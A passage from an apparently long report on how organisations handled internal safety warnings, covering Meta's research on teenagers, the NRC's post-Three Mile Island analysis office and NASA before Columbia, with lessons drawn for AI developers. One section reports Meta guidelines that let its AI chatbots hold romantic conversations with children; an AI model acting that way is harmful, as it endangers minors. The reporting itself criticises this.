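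Fortune (2023), citing the complaint, reports that in early April 2020 Zuckerberg cancelled a meeting on the subject and then vetoed the ban. His alleged reasons were that the concerns were "paternalistic" and, according to Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does ‘very little’ to keep underage users off*, that he had seen "no data" suggesting harm. According to The Hill, Meta responded that every major platform and smartphone camera has filters and that it bans those that directly promote cosmetic surgery, changes in skin colour or extreme weight loss.

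Paternalism is a reasonable objection to a rule for adults but a much weaker one to a rule for 13-year-olds, and a ban for under-18s alone would have avoided most of that objection. A warning about a new feature can rarely meet the demand for data, because the data don't exist until the harm has occurred and somebody has measured it. OpenAI later took the opposite approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it restricted before it had proof of danger. Under a rule like that, the experts' opinion would probably have been enough to restrict the filters until someone had studied them.

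The warning had reached Zuckerberg, the most senior person in the company, in writing and with expert support, so a better reporting line would not have helped. No rule required him to act on an answer he disliked. The warning was vague as a forecast, though. It gave no number or date for the "severe impacts", and a sceptical executive could fairly have asked how anyone would know if it was wrong.

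### Hidden like counts and the changes Meta accepted

Another proposal, Project Daisy, got further. The company introduced it in November 2019, hiding the number of likes on a post from everyone except its author. According to a draft discussion paper, *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), the aim was to relieve teenagers' stress about likes, though internal documents also suggested that it would improve the company's reputation. Researchers combined a 2020 survey of about 100,000 people with app usage data and linked high like counts with feeling worse. Fairplay reports that in tests, Daisy reduced negative comparison with other people by about 2%.

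Instagram made hiding likes an optional setting. Playtech's *Mark Zuckerberg, dat în judecată de un acționar Meta* (2026) reports that a Meta shareholder filed a suit on 17 November 2026 accusing Mosseri of keeping it optional despite the research. No court has tested the claim. A manager could sensibly have doubted that a fall of only 2% justified changing the app for everyone. However, small effects can matter across many millions of teenagers, and an optional setting mostly reaches people who already know that likes upset them.

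In its notes, Facebook credits the research with several other changes: guides on well-being, a way to report content about eating disorders, more control over sensitive posts, and an option to avoid some advertising topics. These all add something that users can ignore, whereas the measures that managers refused or softened would have removed a feature for everyone. Researchers who can only persuade may tend to win the changes that require the smallest sacrifice from a product team, although a handful of cases cannot establish this.

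### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey company Nielsen on a study, code-named Project Mercury, of what happens when people stop using Facebook. The study became public in November 2025 through a filing by American school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. According to Carrier Management (2025), internal documents recorded that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and did not publish the result.

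According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media's Mental Health Impact*, Meta said internally that an "existing media narrative" had influenced the study's results. The filing also quotes one researcher, who wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and cites another employee who compared staying silent about the findings to the conduct of the tobacco industry. Readers have often assumed that the study was about Instagram, partly because early versions of the news reports mentioned it. Reuters corrected this, and its corrected article, *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025), refers only to Facebook.

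Meta says the study's method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). Its spokesman Andy Stone, quoted by Legal Reader, said that people who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting simply because they expect to. He said Meta had designed the study to overcome this expectation effect, but stopped it after a pilot showed that the design did not work.

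This is a serious argument. Participants know whether they have stopped using Facebook, so every study of this kind has the same weakness. A failed pilot is a normal reason to abandon a design, but a weaker reason to stop studying the question. Meta could have changed what people saw without telling them which version they had. For example, its 2020 survey had linked celebrity posts in the main feed with feeling worse, and the company could have shown some users fewer of them. Experimenting on people without their knowledge raises ethical problems, but it was a possible next step for Meta's researchers.

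Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* reports that the school districts also allege Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta could answer that a failed pilot on Facebook did not enable it to do so, but then its ignorance was partly its own choice. Unlike the filter case, which concerned who could change the product, Mercury concerned who could set the researchers' agenda, which is a matter of independence. Researchers whose employer can end a study halfway may never get far enough to issue a warning.

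### Automated reviews and the chatbot rules

Under Meta's old system, privacy and integrity reviewers checked new features for risks such as harm to minors and had to approve updates before they went out to billions of users. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (May 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments.

Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and instantly receives a decision, the risks an AI system has identified, and the requirements the feature must meet before launch. People still review some projects, but no longer by default, and NPR reports that the product team decides whether to ask for a human review. The plan covered sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would keep human experts for new and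 complex issues, according to TipRanks.

Automation makes sense for routine updates because it can give reviewers more time for hard cases. The weak point is how updates are sorted, since the team that wants to launch a feature also describes it, and a questionnaire is least likely to cover risks that nobody has met before. Reviewers used to be able to raise dangers that the engineers had not considered, but now the engineers often have to suspect a danger first. NPR quotes the objection that most engineers are not privacy experts.

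Human approval gives little protection if the approvers accept the risk. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set rules for what the company's AI chatbots could say. The rules allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about children erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

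The danger was visible in the text that staff approved, and any reader who objected could have asked for its removal. Reuters did not name researchers on teenage users among the approvers. A warning from them might have changed the outcome, but lawyers, policy staff and an ethicist hardly needed a survey to see the problem. Perhaps each group read the document for its own purpose and assumed that another had considered children, a common failure when many people must sign the same long text.

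### The lawsuits and their documents

By late 2026 courts had begun to make Meta pay for the conduct that the internal documents describe. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Also in March, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty over harm to children (Morris, *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*). A $25 billion penalty in the same state in October concerned privacy and hate speech. Meta denies that it designed its platforms to addict young people. It settled with two more teenagers in October, one just before jury selection began and the other just after. About 9,800 personal injury cases remained against the four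 largest social media companies, some 2,000 of them from school districts.

The largest settlement came in August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). About $5 billion of that depends on similar agreements by YouTube, TikTok and Snap, according to Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?*. Texas made a separate deal for about $1 billion, and Florida refused to join. For users aged 13 to 17, Meta agreed to hide like counts and restrict cosmetic surgery filters, more than six years after Zuckerberg vetoed the ban on the filters. An independent auditor will check Meta's progress for five years.

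A settlement does not prove that the researchers were right, and a verdict about one young woman does not show how many teenagers Instagram has harmed, or by how much. Some evidence also supports the view that one company can do little alone. A research letter in the medical journal JAMA used phone records from 1,803 young people and found that a two-hour daily limit on Meta's apps would have affected 7.7% of them, compared with 63.1% if five platforms had adopted it together. Two of the letter's contributors have been expert witnesses in social media lawsuits.

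The internal record leans towards warnings that managers ignored, because Haugen chose what to copy, journalists chose what to print, and plaintiffs quote what helps them. Meta has also influenced the selection. On 13 November 2026 plaintiffs asked a federal judge in California to penalise the company for hiding evidence behind attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential. They say that Meta, in a second review under a court-appointed expert, found that it had wrongly withheld or redacted about 93% of the documents examined so far (Infobae, *Demandantes piden sancionar a Meta por usar el secreto legal*, 2026). Clough (2026), in *Meta's 'Privilege Abuse' Warrants Sanctions, MDL Judge Told*, puts the number of documents handed over late in the tens of thousands.

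Meta calls the motion a litigation tactic. It had earlier described the documents it released on a second review as a small fraction of the more than 2.4 million it had handed over. The 93% covers only documents that Meta had held back, and perhaps only the most doubtful of those, not the whole record. The plaintiffs also claim that caps made as corporate gifts for the team that runs Instagram's teenage accounts bore the words "a/c priv" (attorney-client privilege). The caps may have been a joke. But if staff routinely mark awkward findings as legal advice, colleagues elsewhere at Meta may find it harder to see them, and later investigators will have fewer dated warnings to read. Meta has until the end of the year to finish the review, and the next federal trial, over a school district's claim, is due in February.

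## The nuclear analysis office created after Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began to lose cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. Operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency water supply, which left much of the core uncovered. Engineers had described this mistake in writing more than a year before. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, created an office to look for such warnings in the records of every plant. The office lasted 20 years and could recommend action but not order it.

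The operators' mistake was easy to make. The water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit, normally shows how full the circuit is. When the valve at the top of the tank stuck open, pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the circuit was emptying. The operators had learned to fear overfilling, so they cut the emergency water injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the injection alone, even with the valve open.

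### The warnings before the accident

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Babcock & Wilcox had built both reactors. The operators at Davis-Besse also saw the level rise and interfered with the injection, but the reactor was at only 9% power and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The event did no serious harm. It and related analysis led to five written or spoken warnings.

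| Date | Who gave the warning | What they predicted | Who received it | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1977 | J. J. Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox | Operators would cut off injection too early again unless they had clear instructions | Colleagues and managers at the company | One colleague replied that the Davis-Besse operators had acted properly |
| January 1978 | An NRC official | Operators were likely to act wrongly in an event of this kind | Other NRC staff | The NRC did not tell the plants |
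| February 1978 | Bert Dunn, who managed analysis of emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox | At full power, the same event could uncover and damage the core | The company's head of licensing | Managers were still discussing it when the accident happened |
| Early 1978, sent to the manufacturer in April | Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company | In a small leak, the level could rise while pressure fell and mislead operators | Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and its advisory committee on reactor safety | The manufacturer took nine months to answer and told no customers |
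| March 1979 | James Creswell, an NRC inspector responsible for Davis-Besse | Reactors of this make had unresolved safety problems that operators might mishandle | Two of the NRC's commissioners | He met them six days before the accident |

Dunn's memorandum comes closest to anticipating the accident. He wrote that if the Davis-Besse event had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. Three Mile Island was running at almost full power when the valve stuck. Dunn could not say when or where an accident would happen, but he identified the mistake and its consequence, and he proposed a remedy that required little more than a letter to customers.

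Dunn did not write the instructions that customers received. He later testified that he had discussed the issue with a colleague before Kelly's memorandum. Staff who worked with customers worried that leaving the injection on might overfill the circuit, and in August 1978 a manager asked another section to resolve the question. The manager had no answer by the following March. According to the President's Commission, the warning "fell between the cracks", and heeding it could have prevented the accident.

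Each of the others met a different obstacle. Michelson did not work for Babcock & Wilcox and could only wait for its reply. The NRC official's agency could have written to every plant. Creswell spent many months failing to interest his superiors before he went above them. A separate inquiry for the NRC, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, traced Creswell's efforts and concluded in January 1980 that the main weaknesses in reactor safety lay in management rather than hardware.

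The disagreement at Babcock & Wilcox had a technical basis, since overfilling the circuit could also do damage. But the company had evidence it did not use. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants before Three Mile Island, and it had not told its customers. None of the nine events melted a core, but the fault could still have been very dangerous. Even if every stuck valve had a one in ten chance of leading to core damage, there would be a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that nine in a row passed safely. Dunn learned more from a single event by asking what would have happened under slightly worse conditions.

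### Too many reports and nobody to read them

Plants already had to report events to the NRC, but the requirements varied from plant to plant and did not separate significant events from trivial ones, according to the history in *Proposed Streamlining and Consolidation of AEOD Functions and Responsibilities* (Callan, 1998). The staff received more reports than they could study, a difficulty that the earlier example of reporting rates leaves out.

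The NRC's predecessor set up an Office of Operations Evaluation in 1972 to do this work, but a reorganisation dismantled it in 1975. In 1978 Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found that the NRC had no systematic programme for analysing operating experience and passing on its lessons. In February 1979 the commissioners asked for a briefing, but the accident happened before they received it.

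After the accident, investigators found an even earlier precursor, a nearly identical event in 1974 at the Beznau plant in Switzerland, which the NRC had not heard of. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations, found that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies behind the accident for some time. It had not considered most of them important because its strategy for licensing reactors concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe.

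Yet the government-funded Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, calculated in the mid-1970s that smaller leaks were much more likely than large ones and could do as much damage. The President's Commission judged from the study's figures that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the 400 or more reactor-years that American plants had accumulated. The study gave a rough frequency and Dunn described the mechanism, but nobody at the NRC had the job of putting such findings together.

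The plant's operator was no better prepared. Technical analysts without nuclear training screened reports from other plants and passed summaries to colleagues, sometimes months later. The training department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. No group at the company was specifically responsible for receiving employees' safety concerns.

### An office outside licensing

The NRC's top staff manager, the Executive Director for Operations, set up a task force on 24 April 1979, less than a month after the accident. Its report, *Operational Safety Data Analysis and Evaluation*, compared several ways to organise the work. The commissioners and staff agreed that a separate group was necessary, but debated how independent it should be of the people who licensed and inspected plants. In July the commissioners approved the Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data,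 usually called AEOD. An interim office opened in October. Its first director was Michelson, an engineer whose own analysis had gone unanswered for nine months, the kind of delay the office was supposed to prevent.

The office reported directly to the Executive Director, not to the heads of licensing or inspection. The commissioners also told each of the other main offices to keep its own capacity to analyse events, and accepted that this would duplicate work. By June 1984, four other offices had set up procedures for analysing events, according to the NRC's *Analysis and Dissemination of Operating Experience*.

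On the five questions put to AI developers, the analysis office had strong access and a short route to the top, but no authority to make decisions about plants. Its formal purpose was to analyse data from everything the NRC licensed and recommend action by other offices. The agency's directive on operational data, in NRC's *Operational Safety Data Review* (1995), made an official other than the analysis office's director responsible for directing the responsible offices to take the required action. An analyst who thought a valve was dangerous therefore had to persuade the people who had licensed it, or their superior.

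Michelson attended the meeting held to hear the office's first report. The NRC's chairman, John Ahearne, said there that he expected many more, according to an NRC transcript. Ahearne was one of the two commissioners Creswell had gone to see in March 1979.

The office's independence was also limited. It was part of the NRC, and the Executive Director who received its reports also managed the offices it criticised. In 1985 Congress required a study of whether an independent organisation should investigate reactor events, much as separate accident boards investigate air crashes. Brookhaven National Laboratory judged the NRC's own investigations competent but suggested improvements, and the agency created an Incident Investigation Program in response. The NRC cited that programme when members of Congress pressed for an outside body. In 1987 the analysis office took on several new jobs, including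 emergency response and technical training, which made it larger and less focused on its original purpose.

### Event reports in a standard form

The office could do little with reports that differed from plant to plant. In May 1982 the NRC proposed a rule for Licensee Event Reports, which plant operators must send in writing after certain events, and it published the final version in July 1983. The rule replaced varying local requirements with one national list of reportable events, such as an unplanned start of a safety system or a fault that could have stopped one from working. It also required each report to include the sequence of events, the causes, and the equipment that failed.

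The reporting rule gave the office a strong right of access. An operator could not decline to report an event because it was embarrassing, and the rule covered events that had harmed nobody. Every plant also used the same definitions, so an analyst could compare failures at plants in different states and search for a shared cause.

Even standard reports do not support some kinds of analysis, because they record only events that meet the rule's criteria and so give a poor count of how often the same equipment worked as intended. Brookhaven National Laboratory studied whether the NRC could modify the system, as the analysis office had proposed, or supplement it with data better suited to statistical work. A more basic limitation is that an operator can report only what its staff have noticed and recognised as a problem.

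### How precursor analysis works

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme formalises the question Dunn had asked about Davis-Besse, using event reports to estimate how close a plant came to an accident. The agency's research office published the first results, covering 1969 to 1979, in June 1982, and the analysis office later took over the programme.

1. Analysts screen the reports and set aside events that could not have affected the cooling of the core.
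2. They decide whether the event was an initiating event, such as a stuck valve or a loss of outside power, or a condition, such as a pump that would have failed if anyone had needed it.
3. They put the event into a mathematical model of that particular plant. The model lists the systems and human actions that stand between a fault and core damage, with a failure probability for each. Analysts change the probability of whatever actually failed to 1 and usually leave the rest at their normal values.
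4. They add up the probabilities of every sequence in the model that ends in core damage. For an initiating event, the total is the conditional core damage probability: the chance that the core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong.
5. For a condition, they calculate the chance of core damage over the time the fault lasted and subtract the chance for the same plant without the fault.

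An event counts as a precursor if its result is at least one in a million (10⁻⁶). If the result is at least one in a thousand (10⁻³), the event is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

In an invented example, a relief valve sticks open, and the core is damaged only if two more things go wrong. The operators must fail to close the backup valve in time, with a probability of 0.05, and the emergency injection must fail or be turned off, with a probability of 0.02. If these are independent, the conditional probability of core damage is 1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, exactly at the upper threshold. But if the operators misread the water level, they are likely to make both mistakes, as happened at Three Mile Island. If there is a 0.5 chance that they turn off the injection once they have missed the valve, the result is 0.025, or 25 times higher. The estimate therefore depends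 heavily on how analysts treat human error.

The most striking real example comes from Davis-Besse, the plant of the 1977 event. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking cooling water, which contains boric acid, had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's head. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which designers had not intended to hold the pressure, was still containing the water. The NRC analysed this as a condition lasting one year, up to the shutdown in February 2002, and combined it with two other faults found at the plant. The weakened head made a large leak more likely. Debris that could have blocked a water intake, and a weakness in the high-pressure injection pumps, made it more likely that cooling would fail after a leak. In outline, the calculation was:

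increase in probability = P(leak) × P(cooling fails after a leak), minus the same product for a sound plant

The NRC calculated that the faults alone raised the probability of core damage in a single year by about 6 in 1,000. That increase was six times the threshold for a significant precursor and 6,000 times the threshold for any precursor. It was also 60 times the NRC's benchmark for an acceptable reactor, which is a core damage frequency of no more than one in 10,000 per year.

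One year without an accident cannot test such a figure, but with about a hundred reactors, analysts can add up the results for many events and compare the total with the number of accidents. The first report identified 169 precursors and estimated that severe core damage would occur about once in 220 to 590 reactor-years. The industry's own safety institute thought this estimate was much too pessimistic. The two sides disagreed about assumptions that both could inspect, such as the likelihood that operators would recover from a fault. AI developers have no comparable record to pool, and OpenAI had no model of its test environment to which it could add the message board its staff saw in May 2026.

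A more serious weakness of precursor analysis as a way to anticipate risk is that it begins with an event report, so it ranks faults that somebody has already found. The NRC calculated the figure of 6 in 1,000 after the hole had been discovered.

### How the recommendations fared

Some of the analysis office's recommendations became instructions to the whole industry. In the 1980s it studied failures of the compressed-air systems that move valves. Dirty or wet air could disable several safety valves at once, but operators tended to treat these systems as ordinary equipment. In August 1988 the agency's licensing side asked every plant to check the quality of its compressed air and verify that the valves would work as designed if the air supply failed. The office's work on cooling-water systems contributed to a similar request the next year.

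The office had less success with a danger that had not yet produced an event. In 1981 it warned that a broken pipe in the emergency shutdown system of some reactors could release water into the space housing the pumps needed to cool the core. Licensing staff examined the scenario that year, judged it unlikely, and asked for better inspection and procedures. This may have been sensible, but it was also what one would expect when a unit can only recommend, because years of failure reports persuade other offices more easily than a scenario nobody has seen.

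The public record contains no simple success rate for the office. When Callan proposed abolishing it, he listed its functions and costs in detail but did not count the recommendations that other offices had adopted or the accidents it might have prevented. Prevented accidents would have been much harder to measure than savings, since nobody can observe an accident that did not happen.

### Why the NRC abolished it

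The NRC (1999) traces the reorganisation to January 1998, when the commissioners asked staff to look for efficiencies in the review of operating events. By September they supported moving the office's functions elsewhere, and Callan, then the Executive Director for Operations, sent them a plan on 1 October. The office had 88 full-time posts, excluding five assigned to the regions. The plan would reduce the 88 to 76 in the following financial year, and about ten of the 12 cuts would come from lower overheads and less duplication. The group studying operating experience would shrink from 30 posts to 24.

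Callan argued that the case for an independent office of that size was weaker than it had been 20 years before. He said that plants now reported events under better rules, the NRC had inspectors based at reactors, and the licensing office paid more attention to operating experience. The industry also had its own body for sharing lessons, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, founded in 1979.

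Each of these points was fair, but the commissioners had deliberately created the overlap that Callan wanted to remove. In 1979 they wanted two groups to look at the same data in case one missed something. In 1998 the same arrangement appeared in the budget as a redundant function. Duplication is not always valuable, however. The warnings before Three Mile Island had reached many readers without effect, and none of those readers had a duty to follow them up.

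Ten of the 16 functions concerned with operating experience, including the precursor programme, went to the research office. Three went to the licensing office, one to the office for nuclear materials and one to the Executive Director. The remaining function, studying events involving nuclear materials, ended. Callan thought the research office could preserve an independent view because its legal role was to carry out independent safety research.

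The commissioners approved the plan on 10 December 1998 with some protections (Hoyle, 1998, *Staff Requirements*). The functions were to stay independent of licensing, and the head of research was to give the former event analysts a way to reach him or her directly about significant safety issues. The commissioners also told the research office not to spend scarce resources on incidents "that are not risk significant". This is a sensible way to save effort, but analysts may not know that an incident is significant until they have studied it. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse, which happened with the reactor at 9% power and caused no damage, could easily have been judged not risk significant.

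The office closed in 1999. That November, the NRC told plants in *Sources of Information Previously Published in the AEOD Annual Report* (1999) that it would no longer publish the office's annual report. The history fits David Woods's warning about fading attention, and the earlier office had survived only three years. By 1998 there had been no comparable American accident for almost two decades. The NRC could take this as evidence either that the office was working or that it was no longer needed.

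### The hole at Davis-Besse

The damaged reactor head was found about three years after the office closed. An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the damage was preventable, and that the agency, the plant's operator and the industry had failed to review and follow up relevant operating experience, which had been the abolished office's purpose. Greenpeace's *Davis Besse Nuclear Incident*, a collection that includes an unedited draft of the task force's report, ranks the event as the fifth most dangerous nuclear incident in the United States since 1979. Greenpeace opposes nuclear power, but the NRC's estimate also places the event among the most serious.

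The general danger was well known, and the NRC had written to plants about boric acid corrosion in 1988 after leaks at other reactors. At Davis-Besse, staff photographed rust-coloured deposits on the reactor head during a shutdown in 2000, and rust particles kept clogging the filters of an air monitor inside the building. These clues were in different records, and nobody combined them to infer that acid was dissolving the head.

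The NRC did foresee a related danger. In 2001 inspectors at another plant found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor head. If a crack ran all the way round a nozzle, the pressure could eject the nozzle and open a large leak. That August the agency asked the plants most at risk to inspect their reactor heads by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until the plant next shut down to refuel. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

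NIRS, a campaign group that opposes nuclear power, quotes a status report by NRC staff from 30 November 2001. The staff acknowledged that the risk of running with such cracks might exceed the agency's normal guidelines, but thought it would not be an undue risk to the public. NIRS plotted the staff's range of estimates on a chart from the NRC's guidance and found that part of it fell in the region where the guidance does not allow an activity.

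The NRC had a dated warning, a numerical estimate and the legal power to stop the plant, but it chose to wait about six weeks past its own deadline. In December 2002 its inspector general found that it had waited in large part to limit the cost to the operator, a finding the agency's chairman rejected. Analysts with more independence could have written a stronger memorandum in November 2001, but managers would still have made the decision, and they had to weigh the memorandum against the cost of a shutdown.

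It is much less certain that the analysis office would have recognised the corrosion. Investigators thought the damage had been developing for at least four years, so it probably began while the office was still open. But the office's analysts worked mainly from event reports, and none described the corrosion because the plant's staff had not understood what they were seeing. The best argument that abolition mattered is that after 1999 several offices held parts of a job that one director had previously had to answer for, and a task force on operating experience was needed to bring the work together again. The NRC later gave a single branch, inside the office that licenses reactors, the job of screening reports and passing on their lessons.

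## NASA's safety organisation before and after the Columbia accident

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank shortly after launch 16 days earlier and struck the left wing. According to a NASA case study (2011), the foam was 21 to 27 inches long and hit the wing at more than 400 miles an hour. The impact made a hole in the wing's front edge, which let in hot gas during the return. Photo analysts noticed the strike the day after launch, so NASA had two weeks to work out how it would affect the landing. Safety staff attended the main meetings in those two weeks and raised no objection.

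### Safety offices paid by the programmes they checked

In 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, called for a safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout NASA and no ties to the programmes. NASA opened a headquarters safety office that July. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), its head did not get that authority, and safety staff elsewhere in NASA still depended on programmes and centres for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to check. It recommended central funding, which NASA had still not introduced in 2003.

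In 1996 NASA began handing most shuttle operations to one contractor, United Space Alliance. The agency gave up tens of thousands of mandatory inspection points, lost many of its safety experts, and relied more on reviews and statistics. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress had created after a fatal fire in 1967, reviewed the contract in 1996 and found no unacceptable new risk. In 1999, after several close calls, another review team found that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risk, and that its safety organisation was not independent enough.

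A 2002 task force supported by the RAND Corporation reported that NASA had no truly independent safety function with authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed that launch approval should require three "keys", one held by an independent safety body. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this scheme imperfect but agreed that such a body should be able to stop a launch or intervene during a flight.

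The reviews of 1990, 1999 and 2002 all identified the weakness before the accident, but none predicted a particular failure. The panel's favourable verdict of 1996 shows that an independent body can also be wrong.

### How foam strikes became normal

NASA's original design rules did not allow the fuel tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. The shuttle was protected from heat by fragile tiles and, on the front edges of its wings, panels of reinforced carbon. Its designers assumed that only tiny objects would ever hit this protection. But Columbia needed more than 300 new tiles after its first flight in 1981, and debris struck the shuttle on every later flight.

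The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger accident, used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen. It can occur without anyone breaking a rule. Engineers examine a departure from the design and find a reason to tolerate it, and the next flight lands safely. When the same thing happens again, people compare it with the last case instead of the original requirement. Seals of the kind that failed in the Challenger accident had been damaged on earlier flights, and managers had taken the safe landings as evidence that the damage was acceptable.

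The same happened with foam. The largest pieces tended to come from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, where a strut joined the tank to the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how managers dealt with each case.

| Flight | What happened | How NASA disposed of it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | A piece of 19 by 12 inches came off the left bipod ramp | Closed the case after repairing the tiles, without correcting the cause |
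| December 1988 | Debris from a booster knocked off a tile and damaged the structure beneath | Changed the booster material |
| June 1992 | A piece of 26 by 10 inches caused the largest area of tile damage so far | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another "not considered a flight or safety issue" |
| November 1997 | Foam from another part of the tank caused unusually heavy damage | Kept the case open for nine more flights, then judged the shedding "acceptable" |
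| October 2002 | A piece of 4 by 5 by 12 inches hit a booster | Assigned an "action" due after the next flight |

The 1988 flight should have been the clearest warning. The shuttle's commander thought it looked as if someone had fired a shotgun at it. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and he later told the Board that the heat might have burned through without the plate. In 1992 another shuttle returned with two gouges in a carbon panel on its right wing. The safety office was still concerned two days before the next launch, but managers cleared the flight and attributed the gouges to orbital debris.

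NASA's rules required managers to resolve an "in-flight anomaly", or prove it harmless, before the next launch. Managers had given that label to every earlier bipod foam loss they knew of. In October 2002 they chose "action" instead, against the photo analysts' recommendation, and the deadline for explaining the foam loss slipped until after Columbia's flight. The rule applied automatically once managers used the anomaly label, but the managers deciding whether to use it were under pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, a date that headquarters had put on a countdown screensaver.

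At the review before the next flight, the tank's managers argued that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights, three of which had known losses from the bipod ramp. Only those three flights provided evidence about what a large piece from the ramp could do. Even if every such loss had a 63% chance of destroying the shuttle, three in a row would pass harmlessly 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Engineers had physical reasons to think the danger was much smaller, since foam is light, but three flights were too few to establish that. Treating all 112 flights as tests made the evidence look far stronger, since the same calculation then gives an upper limit of under 3% instead of 63%.

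The headquarters safety office presented an estimate that there was a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area on the next flight. Its sample left out three known losses, included the right-hand ramp, which had never shed foam, and ignored the flights without usable pictures. The Board later found losses on seven of the 72 flights with adequate pictures of the left ramp, or about 10%. A separate safety office had therefore understated the risk about tenfold. The head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, questioned the rationale at the meeting, and the participants changed the description of foam from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk", but the flight still went ahead.

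In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated the chance of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about one in 1,000 per flight. They attributed about 40% of that risk to debris, and 85% of the total risk to 15% of the tiled area. NASA praised the study but did not fully use it. The study concerned tiles, so it would not have predicted the hole in a carbon panel that destroyed Columbia, but it treated debris as a risk that could be calculated.

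### Three requests for pictures

On 17 January 2003, the day after launch, the photo analysts saw that something large had hit Columbia's left wing, but no camera showed the damage. Military satellites or ground telescopes might have been able to show it. Bob Page, who led the group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to help obtain images. Hale knew how to make such requests and agreed to explore the possibility, but did not telephone the Defense Department until 22 January.

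Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance formed the Debris Assessment Team to judge whether the strike was dangerous. NASA had a standard procedure for this kind of group, called a Tiger Team, which had defined duties and a link to the mission's managers, but nobody gave the new team that status. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, it was in "organizational limbo", with no guidance beyond a date for its results.

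Two more requests for images followed on 21 January. Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance, phoned Lambert Austin, who ran shuttle integration at NASA, on behalf of staff on the team. Austin called a military liaison but stressed that he was only gathering information. After its first formal meeting, the team also asked its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, to seek images. He wrote to his superior in the engineering directorate, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He explained that without better pictures the answers might range from acceptable to "horrible", and nobody could narrow the range.

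The next morning the military began to plan the images of Columbia, and within 90 minutes NASA cancelled the request. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had asked several managers and a flight director whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and later said publicly that she had not known it wanted them. According to notes the Board obtained, she said that nothing could be done about any damage. She was also concerned that turning the shuttle would take time from its scientific work.

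The engineers then learned that they needed to show a "mandatory need", a term most of them could not later define for investigators. They wanted pictures to find out whether the shuttle was in danger, but could not get them without first showing that it was. Rocha drafted an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. When a colleague in mission operations offered another way to request the pictures the next day, he declined because he expected the same answer.

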